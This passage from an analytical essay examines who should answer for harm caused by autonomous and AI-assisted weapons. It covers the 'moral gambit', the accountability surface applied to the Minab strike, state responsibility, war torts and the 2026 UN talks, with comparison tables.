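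Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard developed a more demanding version in 2022. They call their central idea a "moral gambit", as quoted in Chomanski's *A Moral Bind?* (2023), the main published reply to them. They argue that designers, developers and commanders know they cannot predict everything an autonomous weapon will do, so if they go ahead, they accept moral responsibility for the unpredicted effects as well as the intended ones.

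Taddeo and Blanchard attach several safeguards to the gambit. People must be able to interpret the system and assess how predictable it is, and those who take the gambit must understand it as well as anyone can. They must justify each use by weighing its risks against its benefits and showing that it is necessary. The military must have a process for finding and correcting mistakes, and auditors must examine both the weapon and how the military buys and deploys it. Taddeo and Blanchard would allow the gambit only for non-lethal uses, so their version cannot make an autonomous killing acceptable.

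This may be unfair to the person who accepts responsibility. Suppose 50 commanders deploy the same system after the same careful checks, and each deployment has a 2% chance of causing serious damage that nobody foresaw. On average, one of the deployments will cause such damage. The commander responsible for it was no more careless than the other 49, so punishing that commander for the damage would largely mean punishing bad luck. It would be fairer to judge all 50 on whether the risk was worth taking. The unlucky commander would then owe the victims an explanation and help in putting things right.

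Accepting responsibility also has to be a real choice. A general who can refuse to field a weapon has control over the risk when making that decision, even without any control over the weapon later, but a captain whose superiors hand him a form after the weapon has arrived does not. If superiors could pass the responsibility down to him, the proposal would create a moral crumple zone in which he had formally agreed to take the blame. Champagne and Tonkens's insistence on high rank is therefore the most valuable part of their version.

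The gambit gives victims the name of someone responsible and removes the excuse that nobody could have predicted the harm. It doesn't provide compensation by itself, and Taddeo and Blanchard leave legal responsibility for later discussion. Chomanski argues that moral responsibility means little inside an institution unless it has legal, professional or reputational consequences, and he doubts that a military would impose any.

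His main example is the 2021 Kabul strike, in which seven of the ten civilians killed were children. The Pentagon admitted a "tragic mistake", but an investigation found no violation of law and left discipline to commanders. Two senior generals recommended punishing nobody, and the defence secretary agreed. Chomanski also cites Amnesty International's 2014 report on Afghanistan, which described US military justice as self-policing. Troops had little reason to report possible crimes, and the commander who decided whether a case went to trial might be the one whose judgment was in question. There was also little outside scrutiny, with only ten reporters covering the Pentagon full-time in 2010.

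This is a strong objection to trusting a military with its own gambits, and the Patriot deaths and the long silence over Minab fit the pattern. But the Kabul strike is not a direct test of the proposal. Nobody had accepted responsibility beforehand for the strike's unforeseen effects, so the generals could reason that nobody should suffer for it because nobody had broken a rule. A recorded acceptance would make that reasoning harder. It would have little effect, though, unless someone outside the chain of command enforced it, which Taddeo and Blanchard's safeguards do not guarantee.

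Chomanski also worries that the gambit might make commanders too cautious. He compares this with a familiar criticism of the US Food and Drug Administration, that officials get blamed for approving a harmful drug but not for deaths caused by delaying a useful one. In the early 1980s an agency team was ready to approve the first genetically engineered insulin after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. A supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign, because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong. A commander who would personally answer for an autonomous weapon might likewise leave it in storage, even when using it would save lives.

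Unlike drug regulators, commanders may see their own soldiers die if they do nothing. Chomanski addresses this difference with the example of Srebrenica, where UN peacekeepers did not intervene as Bosnian Serb forces murdered about 8,000 Bosnian Muslim men and boys in 1995. Their mandate allowed lethal force only in self-defence. Later missions received broader mandates to protect civilians but still rarely used force, and two legal scholars blamed this partly on peacekeepers who "fear penalties for action rather than for inaction".

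Chomanski grants that the peacekeepers had many other reasons for holding back. The example suggests that commanders are most likely to be too cautious when the people at risk are strangers, because they then lose little by doing nothing. A military could make this less likely by also recording and reviewing decisions not to deploy a system, so that commanders would have to justify those decisions too.

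### The accountability surface

A gambit covers only the decision to use the weapon, but a strike results from many decisions. In *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies*, Holland Michel (2024) argues that the debate wrongly treats autonomy and accountability as either present or absent. He adapts the idea of an "attack surface" from computer security, where it means the extent to which a system is exposed to hackers. An organisation's accountability surface is the degree to which the people involved in using force can be held accountable for undue harm, so a larger one is better, unlike an attack surface.

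He proposes that militaries ask of every new tool whether it will make that surface larger or smaller. The question applies equally to software that only sorts intelligence and to weapons that fire by themselves, so governments could act without first agreeing on a definition of autonomy. He then recommends listing every way the system or a person using it might fail, and asking of each failure, "With whom would the buck stop?" He also wants militaries to plan for failures nobody listed, study the biases that make people follow bad advice, and publish what they will do when harm occurs.

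Holland Michel wrote before the strike on Minab, but his method is easy to apply to it, from procurement to the review afterwards.

| Stage | Failure | Who would have to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Nobody ensured that Maven would flag old records | Unclear: the Pentagon wrote the requirements and Palantir knew the product |
| Target records | The entry for the building stayed wrong for about ten years | The Defense Intelligence Agency, but no publicly named person |
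| Staffing | Cuts stopped work on the no-strike lists | The defence secretary, to Congress |
| Approval | The commander relied on the wrong record | That officer, to superiors in the military |
| Review after the strike | The Pentagon withheld the findings | The defence secretary again |

The exercise exposes two problems that the Pentagon could have found before the war. Nobody was clearly accountable for the missing warning, and the official accountable for the staff cuts would also control the report on their consequences. An outside body could have taken over the report without interfering in operational decisions.

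Holland Michel thinks automation tends to reduce what people can be held accountable for. They cannot reasonably answer for machine errors they could not have detected, and one error can carry through several later decisions by people who also could not see it. He does not think better accuracy resolves the problem, because a tool can make unintended harm less likely and also make it less likely that anyone will answer for the harm that remains.

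He is right that these are separate quantities, but one can improve while the other gets worse. Suppose a military wrongly kills 100 people a year and somebody properly answers for 30% of those deaths. A new tool reduces the deaths to 60, but somebody answers for only 10% of them. The surface has shrunk, yet the number of deaths for which nobody answers has fallen from 70 to 54. Most people would accept that tool, though they might reasonably demand that the military restore accountability. If the tool's speed led the military to double its strikes, there would be 120 wrongful deaths and nobody would answer for 108 of them.

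He is also too lenient with designers. He argues that engineers acting in good faith would have fixed any fault they knew about, and that no one can be blamed for a problem nobody knew about. This is true of faults that no reasonable test would have revealed, but an engineer who never ran the obvious test may be negligent despite acting in good faith. Others at the company may also know about a fault that the engineer who could fix it doesn't know about.

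The most serious objection is that a longer list of responsible people can make each of them harder to hold to account. Holland Michel concedes this about a UN diagram that spread human involvement across every stage of a weapon's life, noting that more points of contact might make it harder to work out who is responsible. This is Nissenbaum's problem of many hands. A military could use a chart with 50 names on it to argue that each person contributed too little to be held responsible.

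The reply is that the list has to be made in advance and organized by type of failure. If one official has already accepted responsibility for stale target records, she can't later shift the blame to 49 colleagues. But the method gives no one the power to punish people who ignore it, so it works best as preparation for review by a body that can hold them accountable, such as a court, a legislature or an independent inspector.

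### State responsibility and war torts

The three proposals so far would hold individuals accountable. Under the doctrine of state responsibility, the state itself answers for what its armed forces do, even when they exceed their orders. If their conduct breaches one of the state's international obligations, the state must end the breach and make full reparation, which can include compensation. A claimant must prove that the breach occurred, but generally not that any soldier intended it.

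State responsibility is hard to enforce because usually only another state can bring a claim, and an international court can hear it only if both states have consented to its jurisdiction. For example, Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice over the airliner that the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down in 1988. They settled in 1996, before any judgment, and the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting liability. That was more than $200,000 for each person killed, but it took almost eight years and depended on a government willing to sue.

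The rules also leave a gap when an attacker takes every feasible precaution and still kills civilians by mistake. The state may not have breached any obligation, so it may owe nothing. The American legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed filling this gap with "war torts". A tort is a civil wrong, usually remedied with money rather than prison. In a 2016 article, she argued that autonomous weapons could sink a cruise ship or destroy a village without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly, so nobody would have committed a war crime. She proposed that states pay for serious violations of the law of war, whatever any individual intended. In a 2022 article, she extended the proposal to civilian harm caused by lawful attacks in war.

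Crootof compares making states pay for harm done by weapons they cannot fully predict with the growth of tort law during the Industrial Revolution, when factories and railways injured people in accidents that criminal law was badly suited to handle. Many legal systems now make a company that uses explosives pay for the damage they cause, however careful it was, because it chose to take the risk and profited from it. The same reasoning applies to a state that fields an unpredictable weapon. Victims could then be compensated without having to find out who wrote the software or what an officer knew, and without the officer having to take the blame.

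Critics can object that this turns civilian deaths into an expense. At the rate of the *Vincennes* settlement, the 157 deaths that Airwars has confirmed at Minab would cost about $33 million, a trivial sum for a military with an annual budget of more than a trillion dollars. Taxpayers would pay it, and the people who set the pace or ignored the old record might not notice. A rich country could pay promptly and call this accountability without changing anything it does.

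Compensation for a death should be compared with the cost of preventing it. Half-hour reviews of the people Lavender listed might have removed one wrongly listed person for about every ten hours of extra work. If only one in ten of those people would otherwise have been killed, preventing a death would have taken about 100 hours. At an assumed $50 an hour, that would have cost $5,000, compared with about $200,000 in compensation. A military that cared only about money would choose the reviews if it expected to pay compensation for more than one in 40 wrongful deaths. If compensation came out of the budget of the command that carried out the strikes, its commander would have a reason to pay attention to it.

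How much a war-torts system would help victims therefore depends on how often they can prove their claims. Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out that when electronic jamming cuts a drone's link to its operators, nobody may be able to verify what it detected or targeted, even after it strikes. The system would need to make the state pay unless the state has a record showing that its weapon did not cause the harm. The Amsterdam court similarly ruled against Uber when the company could not show that its human reviews were real.

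Crootof intends war torts to work alongside criminal law, as civil and criminal law do within countries, so a state's payment to victims would not excuse an officer who knowingly attacked civilians. Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants the companies that build these weapons to be liable, and states to have enforceable duties. A state that had to compensate victims might also demand that its suppliers share the cost, which would give designers a reason to find faults before a sale. To do this, governments that indemnify their contractors, as the United States does for some, would have to withdraw part of that protection.

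The hardest problem is political, because the states most likely to pay would have to agree to the system. Their conduct at the United Nations suggests they won't agree to it soon.

### Human responsibility in the UN talks

Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. On 4 September 2026 its Group of Governmental Experts adopted a report containing "a set of elements of an instrument", according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report understated the group's progress but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

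The parties did not agree to negotiate a binding instrument. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that their review conference ended on 21 November by giving the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to work out an international instrument, and that the parties will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia maintained that existing law already governs these weapons. By one campaign group's count, 98 states supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The Swiss ambassador presiding called the result a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, regretted the failure to agree on a clear and immediate mandate.

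The experts' report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Patriot in its automatic mode would probably qualify. Lavender and Maven probably would not, because a person approved each target, so an instrument based on this description could leave out the systems behind many of the recent disputes. EJIL: Talk! points out that the description is also loose because it covers any weapons and components "operating together". That might include a distant sensor or an analytical program that feeds an autonomous weapon, and those might then need their own legal review.

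The delegates agree on the principle of responsibility. The December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), provides that states, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible and accountable at all times for their decisions about these weapons, because responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". This should apply throughout the weapon's life, which in principle includes design and procurement. A delegation at the September session singled out the same point for support, according to a transcript published by the United Nations.

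The draft was much weaker on the conditions that make responsibility fair. Under it, states "must" ensure individual accountability but only "should" provide understandable displays, guidance and training. "Should" also applied to securing human judgement and control through measures such as limits on targets, duration and area, and a way to deactivate the weapon in time. A state could therefore treat holding an operator accountable as a firm duty and training that operator as a recommendation. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues, by contrast, that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control.

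The draft would also have required states to investigate possible violations through effective "internal mechanisms". After Kabul and Minab, it is hard to be confident that a military can investigate itself well. The draft contained no duty to compensate victims.

In January, Human Rights Watch objected in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) that the December draft had dropped an earlier requirement that a weapon's effects be adequately "predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for their use". That requirement is close to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition, since nobody can understand a system if its effects can't be explained. Similar provisions were back in the text by September, when Human Rights Watch (2026) urged delegates to keep them.

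According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, the chair also moved "context-appropriate human judgement and control" from the part of the text on existing law to the part on obligations specific to these weapons. If control is a new obligation, a state can avoid it by not joining whatever instrument emerges, whereas every state must provide it now if existing law already requires it.

In September, delegates spent part of the final session discussing the chair's decision to replace "human judgement and control" with "control and human judgment", according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Israel welcomed the change because the old phrase could suggest that a person must keep controlling the weapon while it operates, whereas people can also exercise judgment when designing the weapon, planning its mission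 and deciding to activate it. The United Kingdom argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that legal compliance may require. Human Rights Watch wanted the word "human" attached to both judgment and control.

Ireland proposed that people remain able to act on their judgment throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore replied that no one could intervene meaningfully in an air-defence engagement that lasts seconds. The Patriot deaths support Singapore's point about the last seconds. They also support Bangladesh's warning that "indirect" control could become remote or merely procedural, since the Army had plenty of indirect control over Patriot and exercised it badly.

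The ICRC argued that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly. A missile battery could meet that standard through limits set beforehand, if those limits actually prevented it from firing at a friendly jet. The ICRC therefore wanted the listed measures, such as limits on time and area, to be a required minimum. Canada did not regard them as cumulative obligations, a position that would let each state choose among them.

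Panama gave the most direct reason for caring about control, which is that people need it to determine who is legally responsible when an autonomous weapon violates the law. But control before launch may leave very little to investigate. Castellanos-Jankiewicz, criticising the September report, argues that once a drone loses its link, only the inputs made before launch matter for liability. The operators may have chosen a type of target without ever seeing the one the drone hit. He adds that the report assigns no responsibility to the companies that build the systems.

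The talks have therefore produced wide agreement that a machine cannot be blamed, but much less on what states owe the people who will be blamed instead. The table compares the December 2025 draft, whose wording was provisional, with the other proposals. State responsibility and war torts have separate rows because only state responsibility is existing law.

| Proposal | Who answers | To whom | On what evidence | With what consequence |
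|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking and tracing | At least one person in the system's design or use who understood it and their own responsibility for it | Anyone with a fair complaint; the account creates no court | Tests of how the system responds when the facts change, and proof of what the person understood | Blame, with no fixed penalty |
| Responsibility accepted in advance | The designer, developer or commander who accepted the risk | Auditors and superiors, and outsiders only if the military lets them in | A record of the acceptance and of the reasons for using the weapon | Moral responsibility and steps to put things right; Chomanski would add a legal or professional consequence |
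| Accountability surface | The person assigned to each possible failure | Whoever the plan specifies, preferably in public | The list of failures made beforehand, compared with what happened | Whatever the plan specifies; the method has no penalties of its own |
| State responsibility | The state | The injured state, and a court if both states consent | Proof that the state's forces breached international law | An end to the breach and full reparation |
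| War torts | The state | Injured civilians and bereaved families | Proof that the state's forces caused the harm, without proof of individual guilt | Compensation |
| UN draft of December 2025 | States, parties to a conflict and individuals | Mainly the state's own investigators | An internal investigation of possible violations | "Appropriate action", which the draft does not define |
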